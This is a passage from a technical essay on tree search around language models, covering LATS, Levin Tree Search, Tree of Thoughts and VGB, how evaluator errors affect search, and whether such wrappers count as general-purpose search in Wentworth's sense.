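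$$V(s) = \lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s)$$

The simulation runs until the task ends. The environment then supplies a reward, which the program backs up through the tree to update its values. After a failure, the program also prompts the model to write a short reflection on what went wrong, and adds the reflection and the failed attempt to the prompts for later attempts.

Zhou and colleagues tested the wrapper with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The wrapper received feedback from the environment on whether each submitted answer was right. The methods they compared it with used the same setup, so the comparison is fair, but ordinary users have no answer key with which to stop the search.

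| Method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Best of 250 independent attempts with the same tools | 42% |
| LATS, 50 attempts with 5 children per expansion | 63% |
| LATS without reflections | 58% |
| LATS with depth-first search instead of MCTS | 42% |
| LATS without the model's score | 37% |

Fifty attempts with five children each produce about as many proposals as 250 independent attempts, although LATS also generates scores and reflections. The drop to 37% without the model's score is the most useful result here. Even with an answer key at the end, the search did no better than sampling unless it also had some guidance along the way. This supports self-evaluation more strongly than the Blocksworld ablation does, probably because the model scored states after seeing real search results.

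The programming experiments searched without an answer key. For HumanEval, the model wrote four tests per problem, and a program's reward was the share of those tests it passed. Each node was a complete program, so there was no simulation phase. After eight rounds of five programs each, the wrapper submitted the highest-valued program to the real tests. With GPT-4, it solved 92.7% of the problems, compared with 80.1% for the model alone and 91.0% for Reflexion, which repeatedly revises one solution without a tree. The difference from Reflexion is about three problems out of 164.

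Zhou and colleagues also ran Game of 24 with GPT-3.5. LATS solved 44% of the games and RAP solved 40%. Tree of Thoughts, which had become known for its results on this puzzle, solved 20%, close to the 19% that Yao and colleagues had reported for GPT-3.5 in both roles.

These search methods depend on being able to return to an earlier state. A wrapper can restore a conversation or restart a simulated shop, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment.

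### Search without an evaluator

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the step probabilities were already a useful guide. They are also cheap, because the model computes them when it writes the step. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, dropped the evaluator and searched with these probabilities alone. They adapted an algorithm from 2018 called Levin Tree Search, which gives each state the cost

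$$\text{cost}(s) = \frac{g(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of steps so far and $\pi(s)$ is the product of their probabilities. The program then runs a best-first search on this cost:

```
frontier = [the problem, with no steps yet]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    s = the state in frontier with the lowest cost
    remove s from frontier
    if s is a finished answer: return s
    for each distinct step in SAMPLE(s, 3):   # model
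        add (s + step) to frontier
```

Suppose the model proposes two opening steps with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing the number of steps by the path's probability gives scores of 1/0.6 = 1.7 and 1/0.3 = 3.3, and the program extends the first because its score is lower. If that produces two continuations with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, their scores are 2/0.30 = 6.7 and 2/0.12 = 16.7. The other opening step now has the lowest score, so the program goes back to it. A depth-first search would have stayed in the first branch until it found a finished answer or ran out of steps there.

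Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the number of states the program extends before it reaches a finished answer is at most the lowest ratio of depth to probability among the finished answers in the sampled tree. If the answer with the lowest ratio is four steps deep and has probability 0.02, the limit is 4/0.02 = 200. This limit covers reaching any finished answer, right or wrong, and repeated sampling reaches one in every run. If the program instead continued until a goal test accepted that four-step answer, the same argument would give a limit of 200, provided the answer was in the tree. Repeated sampling would need 50 runs of four steps on average, which is also 200 steps. The guarantee alone therefore gives no reason to expect this search to take fewer steps than sampling, which it would do only if it did better than its worst case.

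Pendurkar and Sharon tested Levin Tree Search with four small open models of between one and eight billion parameters on Blocksworld, a logic test called PrOntoQA, and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. They counted every generated step towards the budget, and counted it twice if the search also made a call to evaluate it. When the budget was large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem, Levin Tree Search was more accurate than depth-first search in 21 of 28 task-model combinations and tied in the other seven. The largest gain was on PrOntoQA with Llama 3.1 8B, from 49.0% to 70.4%. Many of the other scores were low for both methods, and neither solved any 12-move Blocksworld problems with Qwen 2 7B.

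The improvement came from more than saving evaluator calls. In the sorting task, depth-first search also used step probabilities and made no evaluator calls, yet Levin Tree Search scored three to five points higher with three of the four models. On a test of 100 problems, this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the other results. Beam search did about as well as Levin Tree Search on the easiest Blocksworld problems but fell behind on harder ones because it extends three states at every depth.

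The experiments didn't include repeated sampling or MCTS, so they show only that this is a good way to order a tree search on a small budget. The method also ranks a step low when the model considers it unlikely, even if the step is right, and there is no evaluator to correct this. Because there are also no evaluation instructions to rewrite, the only way to give the search a new goal is through the proposer's prompt.

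### The designs side by side

In the table, $n$ is the number of steps the model proposes from a state, and $k$ is the number of states the program keeps at each depth. The entries are numbers of calls, which differ in length, so they don't convert directly into tokens or money.

| Design | What it keeps | What it revisits | Source of scores | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $N$ complete answers | Nothing | Evaluator, at the end only | $N$ answers and $N$ scores |
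| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | The best $k$ states at each depth | Nothing | Same model, by verdicts or votes | In Game of 24, $k$ proposal calls per depth and three verdicts per new state |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | The current path and its untried steps | The last state with an untried step | Same model, by verdicts | Proposal calls for each state it enters, and verdicts for each new state |
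| Self-evaluation guided beam search | $k$ states per depth, drawn at random by score | Nothing | Step probability and the same model's correctness score | Up to $nk$ proposals and $nk$ scores per depth |
| Reasoning via Planning | The whole tree, with values and visit counts | Any state in the tree | Same model, plus a programmed rule in Blocksworld | About $n$ proposals and $n$ predicted states per new level, plus scoring |
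| Language Agent Tree Search | The whole tree, failed attempts and reflections | Any state in the tree | Same model, then the environment | About $n$ proposals and $n$ scores per new level, plus one reflection per failure |
| Levin Tree Search | Every state it hasn't yet extended | Any of those states | The proposer's probabilities | Up to $n$ proposals per extended state and no scoring calls |

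## What makes a search general-purpose

These wrappers get their goals from different places. In Levin Tree Search, the goal comes from the proposer's prompt, and in Tree of Thoughts it comes largely from the evaluator's prompt. When Reasoning via Planning solves Blocksworld, part of the goal comes from code. Whether any of them counts as general-purpose search depends on how the term is defined.

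### A goal goes in, a plan comes out

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. His example is a man whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The man did most of these tasks only once, so he can't have had a separate method for each.

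The definition covers only planning, not gathering information or carrying out the plan. It also doesn't require the process to solve every problem, which would be computationally infeasible. Wentworth was asking whether such a process might develop inside trained neural networks, where developers could redirect the system by replacing its goal. But his definition specifies only inputs and outputs, so it applies equally well to a program wrapped around a network.

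Wentworth considers retargetability the key property. A route finder, for example, accepts any start and destination on its map without a change to its algorithm. Retargetability also lets a search call itself on subproblems. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder can first use the same algorithm to look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

Language-model wrappers make little use of this. In Game of 24, each state is a smaller version of the puzzle, but the target is always 24. Reasoning via Planning comes closer, because its steps on word problems are subquestions with their own answers, but the model answers each subquestion directly instead of starting a new search for it.

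### Babble and prune

Wentworth wrote his post after finding that many people pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating whole candidate plans, throwing out the bad ones and repeating. Best-of-N is a pure case. Babble and prune scales badly with the number of details a plan has to get right. Suppose a plan has ten independent details and the generator gets each one right a fifth of the time. A complete plan is right once in $5^{10}$ attempts, or about 9.8 million. A planner that could check each detail before moving on would need about five attempts per detail, or 50 in total.

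In Wentworth's example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store has little free time but many shops to choose from, so they pick a time slot first and then a nearby shop. Choosing the slot rules out most possible trips without listing them. Wentworth makes a similar point about A*, a classical algorithm that always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. When planning a route to Seattle, it finds routes to intermediate cities without having to generate large numbers of complete routes.

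Leon Lang objected in the comments that solving each subproblem still seems to involve babbling. For example, a website that lists open shops has to go through a database to find them. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine once the subproblem is small, and that most of the work goes into breaking the big problem down.

Tree search around a language model falls between these methods. It generates single steps and prunes partial solutions, so it can avoid some of the work in the ten-detail example if the evaluator can tell good steps from bad ones. But it mostly takes the steps in a fixed order, rather than finding the tightest constraint and dealing with it first. The crossword search is a partial exception, since it starts with the words the model is most confident about.

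### Heuristics from relaxed problems

A general-purpose search needs a way to get new heuristics, because one like straight-line distance helps with planning a drive but not with finding housing. Wentworth's main answer is problem relaxation, in which the planner ignores some constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem.

If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line. For an exit three squares east and four squares north, that line is five squares long. No real route can be shorter, because walls only remove routes. The line's length is therefore an admissible heuristic, meaning one that never overestimates the remaining distance. With an admissible heuristic, A* is guaranteed to return a shortest route. The same procedure works for any other exit without a new rule.

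Lang pointed out that relaxing a problem requires already knowing how to divide it into constraints. This is a serious obstacle for a wrapper whose states are paragraphs of English, because the constraints on a half-written proof are harder to list than the walls of a maze.

Wentworth's other answer is that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the exact goal. For example, choosing a time first helps someone with a full calendar plan either a workout or a trip to the cinema. He suggests this is because a few constraints, such as time and money, limit most of a person's plans. Two examples of evaluator judgements from Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference. The judgement that no English word starts with "tzxc" holds for any crossword clue, but the judgement that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24 depends on the target and would be wrong if the target were 6.

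### Four hard cases

A route finder has everything Wentworth describes except breadth. It accepts any destination and its heuristic adjusts automatically, but it can only plan routes. "Fairly broad" is a matter of degree, and a route finder is at the narrow end. Classical planners are a better example because they accept any problem that someone can write in a formal language as a set of objects, possible actions, a starting situation and a goal.

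Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, is harder to classify. It finds the line with the smallest total squared error, which for the points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6) is $y = 0.5 + 2.5x$. A program can calculate this line by inverting a matrix, without considering any other line. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition seems to include this, because a problem goes in and the best solution comes out. He would call matrix inversion a powerful heuristic and keep "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals. On his account, a person who decides to use matrix inversion may still be searching, because they think of the method, judge whether it will work, and would consider something else if the problem had too many dimensions.

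Sourbut allows that least squares could be excluded as too narrow, but the same problem arises with a language model, which accepts almost any goal in English and returns a plan in one call. If its plans were good enough, the model alone would meet Wentworth's definition, and adding a wrapper wouldn't change whether it qualified. So the definition needs something like Sourbut's addition before it can be used to assess a wrapper.

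Weighing proposals isn't enough to make a search general-purpose. Best-of-$N$ with a random scorer generates answers, scores them and picks the one with the highest score, but it does no better than a single sample. If each answer is right with probability 0.02, the selected answer is also right with probability 0.02, whether $N$ is 1 or 100.

Suppose a tree search samples its steps independently and its evaluator flips coins to decide which to keep. Each surviving path is then a chain of thought that the model could have written without the tree. If the search ends with one candidate, it does no better than a single chain. If it ends with five and a reliable goal test checks them, it succeeds more often, but no more often than five independent chains would, because candidates that share early steps also share early mistakes. The search is still retargetable, because changing the goal test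 changes which answers it returns. The same is true of the breadth-first search in the number puzzle, which also has no heuristic.

These cases suggest a stricter standard for wrappers. The choice between candidates must depend on the goal, and choosing at random instead must make the plans worse.

### The heuristic score and the goal test

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes language-model wrappers in the terms of classical search. He writes the starting state as $s_0$, the function that returns the possible next states as $\mathcal{O}$, and the goal test as $\mathcal{G}$. The goal test alone determines what counts as a solution, while the heuristic $h$ only affects the order in which the program looks. In these symbols, A* ranks each state by

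$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ the estimated cost still to come. Sharon separates the two roles because earlier accounts of Tree of Thoughts sometimes ran them together. In the creative writing task, for example, a model does both jobs.

Sharon illustrates the difference with a Blocksworld problem. Block A starts on B, which is on C, and the goal is to have C on B. After two moves, A is on the table and B is on A. The model proposes three next moves:

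| Proposed move | Is it legal? | Steps so far, $g$ | Estimated steps left, $h$ | Does it meet the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put A on C | No, B is on top of A | – | – | – |
| Put C on B | Yes | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Put B on the table | Yes | 3 | about 1 | No |

A validity check removes the first move, the model estimates $h$ for the others, and a simulator runs the goal test.

Suppose the user wants B on the table instead. If they change only the simulator's goal test, the model still ranks putting C on B first, so a search that keeps one state per depth would discard the state that solves the new problem. A best-first search that kept both states would reach that state later, with some extra computation. If the user changes only the heuristic, the search goes straight to the state with B on the table, which fails the simulator's goal test because C isn't on B. The program would then continue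 until it met the old goal. Retargeting the search therefore requires changing both the heuristic score and the goal test.

This doesn't always require two new sets of instructions. In the number puzzle, one new target number was enough for both. Similarly, Yao and colleagues' voting prompt for the writing task has the model decide which choice is most promising for the instruction. Its wording can stay the same for any goal, as long as the program supplies the new instruction with it.

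In Sharon's formalism, the goal is part of the problem prompt, which is included in every call to the model. Editing that prompt once would change the goal for the proposer, the evaluator and any goal test that a model performs, but not for a test written in code. Tree of Thoughts makes this less convenient for Game of 24, because the target appears separately in the evaluator's prompt and the final test, and is missing from the proposer's prompt.

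Sharon also notes that the numbers in most wrappers aren't heuristics in the classical sense. They estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed, so higher is better, whereas $h$ estimates remaining cost. Adding such a score to $g$ would be meaningless. Taking $-\log$ of a success probability gives a number to minimise (0.9 becomes about 0.11 and 0.5 about 0.69), but that number still isn't an estimate of the steps left, and it isn't guaranteed to be admissible.

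### The argument that a wrapper qualifies

The argument that a wrapper is a general-purpose search has three premises: the wrapper accepts goals in ordinary language, it returns plans that score well on those goals, and the searching is part of the reason they score well.

The premise about ordinary language looks safest, because prompts are text and people can describe almost any goal in text. Yao and colleagues list generality among the advantages of Tree of Thoughts, but they mean that single answers, chains of thought and majority voting are all special cases of a tree. A wrapper could be general across methods in this way and still solve only one kind of puzzle.

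In practice, the step format greatly limits the goals a wrapper can be used for. A wrapper that requires three equations, each followed by a list of remaining numbers, can't plan a holiday even if someone rewrites the evaluator's prompt. Yao and colleagues also built a generic version, a two-stage tree, and ran it on school mathematics and yes-or-no questions. Moving it to a new task took a few lines of code, mainly to describe the form of the answer. It works for far more goals because its steps are just "a strategy" and "a solution", but its tree is therefore only two levels deep. So some wrappers are general-purpose, though the ones that accept the widest range of goals search the least.

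Whether a search finds "plans that score well" depends on which score is used. If it is the evaluator's own, the premise is true almost by definition, since the program returns whichever candidate scored highest. A search would meet this standard even with random scores. If they are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of $N$ candidates has an average score of $N/(N+1)$, so the best of nine averages 0.9. Wentworth has in mind a stricter check that judges the plan's consequences against the original goal. That requires a goal test that doesn't simply repeat the evaluator's mistakes. Game of 24 has such a test. A travel plan could be tested by taking the trip, but a model's prediction that the trip would go well is just another heuristic score.

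The strongest objection is that the model may be doing all the problem-solving itself. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples from Game of 24, the evaluator confirms that 5, 5 and 14 can reach 24 by writing 5 + 5 + 14, which solves the rest of the puzzle in a single call. The wrapper keeps only the verdict, "sure", and takes two more rounds to find the same solution again. So some of the search happens in the model's own text.

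The wrapper may still contribute something. Classical search also gets most of its efficiency from its heuristic, and with a perfect heuristic it only has to follow the best-rated move at each step. The Tree of Thoughts evaluator also assesses several alternatives, including some that a single chain would never have reached. Only a comparison with repeated sampling, using the same amount of compute, can show whether this improves the final answers.

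The premise about accepting goals in words is the easiest of the three to satisfy and proves the least. A wrapper can accept a new instruction and keep searching as it did before, so a test also has to check whether new instructions change its search.

### Generating heuristics or only pruning

Yao and colleagues present self-evaluation as a third source of heuristics, alongside rules written by programmers, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, and functions learned from data, as in the Go program AlphaGo. In one sense self-evaluation is general-purpose, because a model can score a partial solution without extra training, even when nobody has written a rule for that problem.

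But it doesn't do what Wentworth describes. Sharon points out that these scores come from patterns the model has learned, not from solving a relaxed version of the problem. Among the wrappers he surveyed, he found none that computed a heuristic from an explicit model of the domain, even where a program could check the finished solution. Reasoning via Planning is arguably a borderline case on Blocksworld, because its count of stacking conditions is a simple programmed heuristic, but it applies that count to a state the language model predicted.

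A Tree of Thoughts evaluator also produces no rule that the program could reuse, so every new state needs another call to the model. Sharon notes that for open-ended tasks, pruning by the evaluator's scores discards lower-ranked branches without showing that they are invalid.

A language model can, however, write a heuristic as a program. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, prompted models to write Python functions that estimate the number of moves left, generating 25 functions for each of eight planning domains. They tried the functions on training problems and kept the best one per domain. A classical planner then used that function on new problems, with no further calls to the model. Some of the new problems were much larger than any in training. The largest Blocksworld problem had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test.

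With heuristic functions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the planner solved 373 of 720 test problems. It solved 120 with no heuristic and 243 with $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$, a standard heuristic that comes from a relaxed problem in which actions can make facts true but never false. In one domain, Floortile, it solved four problems with R1's functions and ten with $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$. Still, the total is good evidence that a model can write reusable heuristics that are sometimes better than a general relaxation.

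This design also separates the heuristic from the goal test. The planner returns only valid plans, so a bad heuristic can slow the search or make it run out of time, but it can't make the planner accept a wrong plan. To change the goal within a domain, a user edits the problem file and doesn't need to change the model's heuristic.

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Wentworth's idea. A language model wrote and repeatedly revised programs that choose which facts about a problem to keep. The planner ignores the rest, solves the simplified problem exactly, and uses the result to estimate how far it is from the goal. Any plan for the real problem also works in the simplified one, so a bad choice of facts can make the estimate less informative but never too high. The program takes the goal as an input, so it can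 choose different facts when the goal changes. With these heuristics, the planner matched or beat the best of five alternatives in four of seven domains.

Both methods need a formal description of the domain, with constraints explicit enough for a program to ignore some of them. They can accept any goal the formal language can express, such as a particular arrangement of 488 blocks, but not a request for a coherent four-paragraph story. Tree of Thoughts can accept that request, but only the model's own evaluations guide the search.

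## How search could reach solutions the model rarely samples

A tree search can only choose among steps the model generates. Any solutions it finds that repeated sampling misses must therefore be ones whose individual steps the model can generate but which it rarely produces in full. Whether search helps with a rare solution depends on what makes it rare.

### One improbable step or many likely ones

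Neither sampling nor tree search will find a solution that contains a step the model never proposes. This may be why the Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. But those failures don't prove that the models can't produce a solution. A model with a 0.03% chance of solving a problem on each sample would still fail on all 10,000 samples about 5% of the time.

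Other solutions are possible but very unlikely. For example, a model might solve each of two ten-step problems in about six of every million chains of thought. In the first problem, nine steps are certain and the other is an idea that the model writes about six times in a million. In the second, the model gets each step right with probability 0.3 if the earlier steps are right. Repeated sampling needs about 170,000 chains on average to solve either problem.

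With a checker that always recognises a right step, the problem that needs the improbable idea still takes about 170,000 proposals, because the model has to write that idea before the checker can accept it. The checker only saves the model from writing the steps that would have followed a wrong one. The other problem takes about three proposals per step, or 33 in total. So search helps most when a solution is a long series of fairly likely steps, and much less when it depends on a single unlikely idea.

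### Ten steps with a perfect checker

The second problem is like the earlier plan with ten details. A whole chain is right with probability $0.3^{10}$, or 0.0000059, so sampling takes about 169,000 chains, or 1.7 million steps. With the checker, it takes about 33 proposed steps, or about 67 calls if each check takes as much compute as a proposal.

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) analyze a model that picks each of $D$ symbols by coin toss when only one sequence is right. They prove that finding that sequence takes $2^D D$ model calls on average by sampling whole sequences, but $2D$ by checking each symbol as it is picked. With 20 symbols, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

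They also show that a test of finished answers can't always replace the step checker. In their construction, the model has a hidden string of $D-1$ bits and can complete a valid answer only after writing exactly that string. Nothing it writes after any other string gives a clue to the hidden one. Any algorithm therefore needs at least $2^{D-1}$ calls on average, or about 524,000 when $D = 20$.

However, a perfect step checker can be as hard to build as a solver. Botta and colleagues give the example of the knapsack problem, where the task is to select numbers that add up to a given total. Checking a finished selection only takes addition, but checking a partial one means working out whether some of the remaining numbers can make up the difference, which is another knapsack problem. The theorem therefore shows how much a good checker would help, but gives no reason to think that one is available.

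With a perfect evaluator, the search also doesn't need to be wide. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) analyses algorithms that can restart the model from any partial solution it has already produced. If the expected number of steps left is known for every state, the best algorithm keeps only one state at a time. It tries steps from that state until one lowers the expected number, then moves to the new state and never needs to return to an earlier one. The resulting tree is a single path with discarded leaves along it, which explains the caterpillar in the title. Breadth is therefore useful in a real search mainly because the evaluator can be wrong.

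Their practical version solved 81% of Game of 24 puzzles using about 15,300 tokens per puzzle, while Tree of Thoughts solved 74% using 19,200. The 81% is the better of two runs, so the gap in success rates is weak evidence. The 19,200 tokens include prompts, and that total fits the earlier estimate of about 14,000 prompt tokens much better than the 1,400 in the original paper.

### Ten steps with an imperfect checker

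Suppose the checker accepts a right step with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. If the model proposes the right step with probability $p$, the checker accepts a proposal with probability

$$A = pa + (1-p)b,$$

and an accepted step is right with probability $q = pa/A$. One pass through $D$ steps takes $D/A$ proposals and produces a right solution with probability $q^D$. If the program starts again after every failed pass, the expected total is

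$$\frac{D/A}{q^D}.$$

| Checker | Accepted steps that are right | Passes that succeed | Expected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.0006% | 1,700,000 |
| Accepts 60% of right steps and 40% of wrong ones | 39% | 0.008% | 258,000 |
| Accepts 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones | 79% | 10% | 295 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 33 |

Search keeps most of its advantage over sampling with a fairly good checker but loses nearly all of it with a poor one. A poor checker improves the choice at each step only slightly, so almost every pass still contains a mistake.

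These numbers depend on several assumptions. One is that the program can recognise a right solution once it is finished, which makes starting again useful. Another is that a wrong step makes the rest of the solution wrong, while the checker keeps accepting later steps at the same rate. The 0.3 must also be the rate on this particular problem, not an average over easier and harder ones.

The most important assumption is that the checker's errors are independent, even when it checks the same step again. Repeated checks can then make even the poor checker useful. If it judges each proposal 101 times, the majority verdict is right about 98% of the time. By using that verdict, the search needs only about 50 proposals and 5,000 checks, instead of 258,000 of each. Azarmehr and colleagues prove a similar general result. An algorithm that can draw fresh, independently noisy estimates of the number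 of steps left can still reach the goal in a number of steps polynomial in the optimal number.

### Mistakes that repeat

A systematic error is one the evaluator makes every time it scores the same partial solution. If an evaluator computes its score from token probabilities, as in self-evaluation guided beam search, the same text always gets essentially the same score, so a second call adds nothing. Neither sampling several evaluations, as Tree of Thoughts does, nor visiting a node repeatedly in MCTS removes a systematic error.

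In the ten-step problem, suppose the checker rejects every wrong step but also has a 10% chance of permanently rejecting each right one. It accepts all ten right steps with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The other 65% of problems stay unsolved at any budget, even though this checker makes fewer mistakes than the one with which the search needed 295 proposals.

Repeated sampling has no such limit. It would need about 730,000 steps to solve 35% of these problems, but it would eventually solve the rest. The search solves far more problems than sampling does in any ordinary number of steps, and sampling overtakes it only when the number is enormous.

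Search can still solve some of the lost problems by a second route. If every step had two acceptable versions and the checker's mistakes on them were unrelated, it would block both versions of a step only 1% of the time, and about 10% of problems would be lost instead of 65%. The checker's mistakes on two wordings of the same idea are unlikely to be fully independent, though.

The program can also occasionally accept a step that the checker rejects. Suppose it does so one time in 20. On a problem with no blocked step, this raises the expected number of proposals from 33 to 90, because some wrong steps now get through. But it also lets the program solve a problem with one blocked step, which it could not otherwise do, in about 420 expected proposals.

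### Sequence-level and action-level coverage

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a general version of the comparison between whole answers and single steps. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the model's distribution over answers of $H$ steps, and let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the distribution a user wants instead. For a goal that is simply right or wrong, $p^*$ is what remains after removing all the wrong answers and rescaling. The two coverage coefficients are

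$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_{y} \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}, \qquad C_{\text{act}} = \max_{h,\,y_{1:h}} \frac{p^*(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}{p(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The sequence-level coefficient $C_{\text{seq}}$ measures how much more likely a whole answer has to become. For a right-or-wrong goal it equals one divided by the model's success rate. The action-level coefficient $C_{\text{act}}$ measures the same thing for a single step, and it equals the largest factor by which one step can raise the chance that the model will finish correctly. (These coefficients have nothing to do with coverage in the sense of pass@k, beyond the name.)

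$C_{\text{seq}}$ is about 169,000 for both problems at the start of this section. $C_{\text{act}}$ is 3.3 for the problem where every step has probability 0.3, but about 169,000 for the one where all the difficulty is in a single improbable idea.

Sampling whole answers takes a number of attempts proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$. Choosing step by step takes time roughly proportional to $C_{\text{act}} \times H$, if the program knows the true value of every partial solution. For a right-or-wrong goal, that value is the probability that the model would reach a right answer from there without help. $C_{\text{act}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{seq}}$ and can be exponentially smaller. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that $C_{\text{seq}}$ can be at least $2^H$ while $C_{\text{act}}$ is at most 2. For a 50-step solution, that is about a quadrillion attempts compared with about a hundred proposed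 steps.

True values usually take too much computation to find, so a program has to use estimates. Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors in these estimates can build up. In their example, the model writes a sequence of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and a sequence is right if it contains no *c*. The evaluator recognises every *c*, but it slightly overrates any sequence that has just added an *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the program picks *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 100 letters, it writes about 52 *a*'s instead of 50, a difference too small to notice. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,240 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many, so its output hardly overlaps with the distribution the user wanted.

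The sequences in that example lose variety, but all of them are still correct. The success rate can fall in the same way. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong, a ten-step solution has no errors 90% of the time, a hundred-step solution 37% of the time, and a thousand-step solution almost never.

In a second example, each step is 0 or 1, more ones are better, and the evaluator's score reflects every step except the latest. Although the score is never off by more than a factor of two, it is the same for all the candidates for the next step, so the program does no better than the unassisted model. The score shows whether the previous step was good, but a program that only moves forward can't use that information.

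### Random backtracking

VGB, Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, gives the program a chance to go back at every move. It treats the tree of partial solutions as a network of paths and walks around it at random. From a partial solution $s$, it chooses between its parent and its possible next states with weights

$$w(\text{parent}) = \hat V(s), \qquad w(s + \text{step}) = p(\text{step} \mid s)\,\hat V(s + \text{step}),$$

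where $\hat V$ is the evaluator's estimate. The theoretical version also stays where it is half the time, a technical device that costs no proposals. Botta and colleagues had earlier used a rule that erases the last few tokens after a rejection, but someone has to choose how many to erase and how often. In VGB, the scores determine this.

In the ten-step problem, a partial solution with seven correct steps has a true value of $0.3^3 = 0.027$. The correct next step has probability 0.3 and leads to a value of 0.09, so its weight is also 0.027. Wrong steps have weight zero, so with exact values the walk is equally likely to go forward or back.

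If the evaluator gives this state a tenth of its true value, the walk enters it from the state above on only one move in 11, instead of one in two. But the weight for going back also falls by a factor of ten, so once the walk is there, it goes forward on ten moves in 11. If the evaluator instead gives the state ten times its true value, the walk enters it too often, but also goes back up on ten moves in 11. The two effects compensate for each other because the same score controls both entering and going back.

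Over a long walk, errors in the scores of intermediate states cancel exactly in the distribution of finished answers, if a reliable goal test scores those answers. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if no score is wrong by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the walk approaches $p^*$ in a number of moves that grows with $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the permitted error factor therefore multiplies the bound on moves by 16. Longer solutions don't make the final distribution worse.

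The drawback is that the walk also goes back when nothing is wrong. With exact values, it takes an average of 100 moves to finish the ten-step problem, while a search that only moved forward would take ten. A 100-step problem takes an average of 10,000 moves. The full guarantee also requires rerunning the walk, because it may stop at an unfinished solution. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a variant with momentum, which tends to keep going in one direction, so it reaches finished answers sooner.

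VGB can't recover a correct step that always scores zero, because the walk never enters that state. The score has to stay above zero and within some factor of the true value. This is a reason to give a step judged "impossible" a very low score, as Tree of Thoughts does in Game of 24 with its 0.001, instead of banning it. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) reports that, as expected, evaluator error slowed a related method for generating continuous data but didn't change where it ended up. With strong error, the method's distance from the target fell from 2.78 after 512 finished samples to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 it reached with an exact evaluator.

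Azarmehr and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They show that an adversary who can change every estimate by a small percentage can prevent any efficient search. The results probably differ because their estimates measure the remaining work rather than the chance of success. In the ten-step problem, one right step reduces the expected number of proposals left from 33 to 30, so a 10% error can hide the progress. The same step more than triples the probability of success, so a 10% error in that estimate makes little difference. An evaluator that estimates the chance of success may therefore be a more robust guide than one that estimates the remaining work.

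### What counts as a good enough score

The guarantee for VGB requires the evaluator's error to be small relative to the true value, which is hard to achieve when that value is tiny. In the ten-step problem, the model's chance of finishing unaided is about 0.00002 after one right step and zero after a wrong one. An evaluator whose estimates can be off by up to 0.01 can't reliably distinguish these two states.

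Accuracy on typical samples is no better as a test of an evaluator. Only 0.24% of the model's chains have their first five steps right, so an evaluator could misjudge all of these, judge every other five-step beginning correctly, and still be right 99.76% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues prove more generally that an evaluator can have a tiny average error on the model's own samples and yet contain no useful information about most of the answers the user wants. This is a serious problem for search, because the solutions that make it worthwhile lie in the part of the tree that ordinary samples rarely reach.

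Beam search can fail even with perfect values when the goal has degrees of success. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, an answer consists of 20 choices between 0 and 1. An answer that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten choices are all 0, and nothing otherwise. If the model chooses at random, answers that start with 0 earn 1/1,024 on average, so an exact average-value score ranks them below answers that start with 1. This remains true through the first ten choices, by which point a beam of up to 512 states will have discarded every answer that starts with 0. But a search that had kept one could easily have finished it, because 0 scores clearly higher than 1 in the last ten choices.

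The difficulty is that the value measures how well the model would do if it continued alone, but the program will keep searching. Sampling steps in proportion to these values gives an average of at least 1/3 here. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also resamples steps at random instead of always keeping the highest-valued one, and warns that widening a search guided by a learned scorer doesn't necessarily improve its results.

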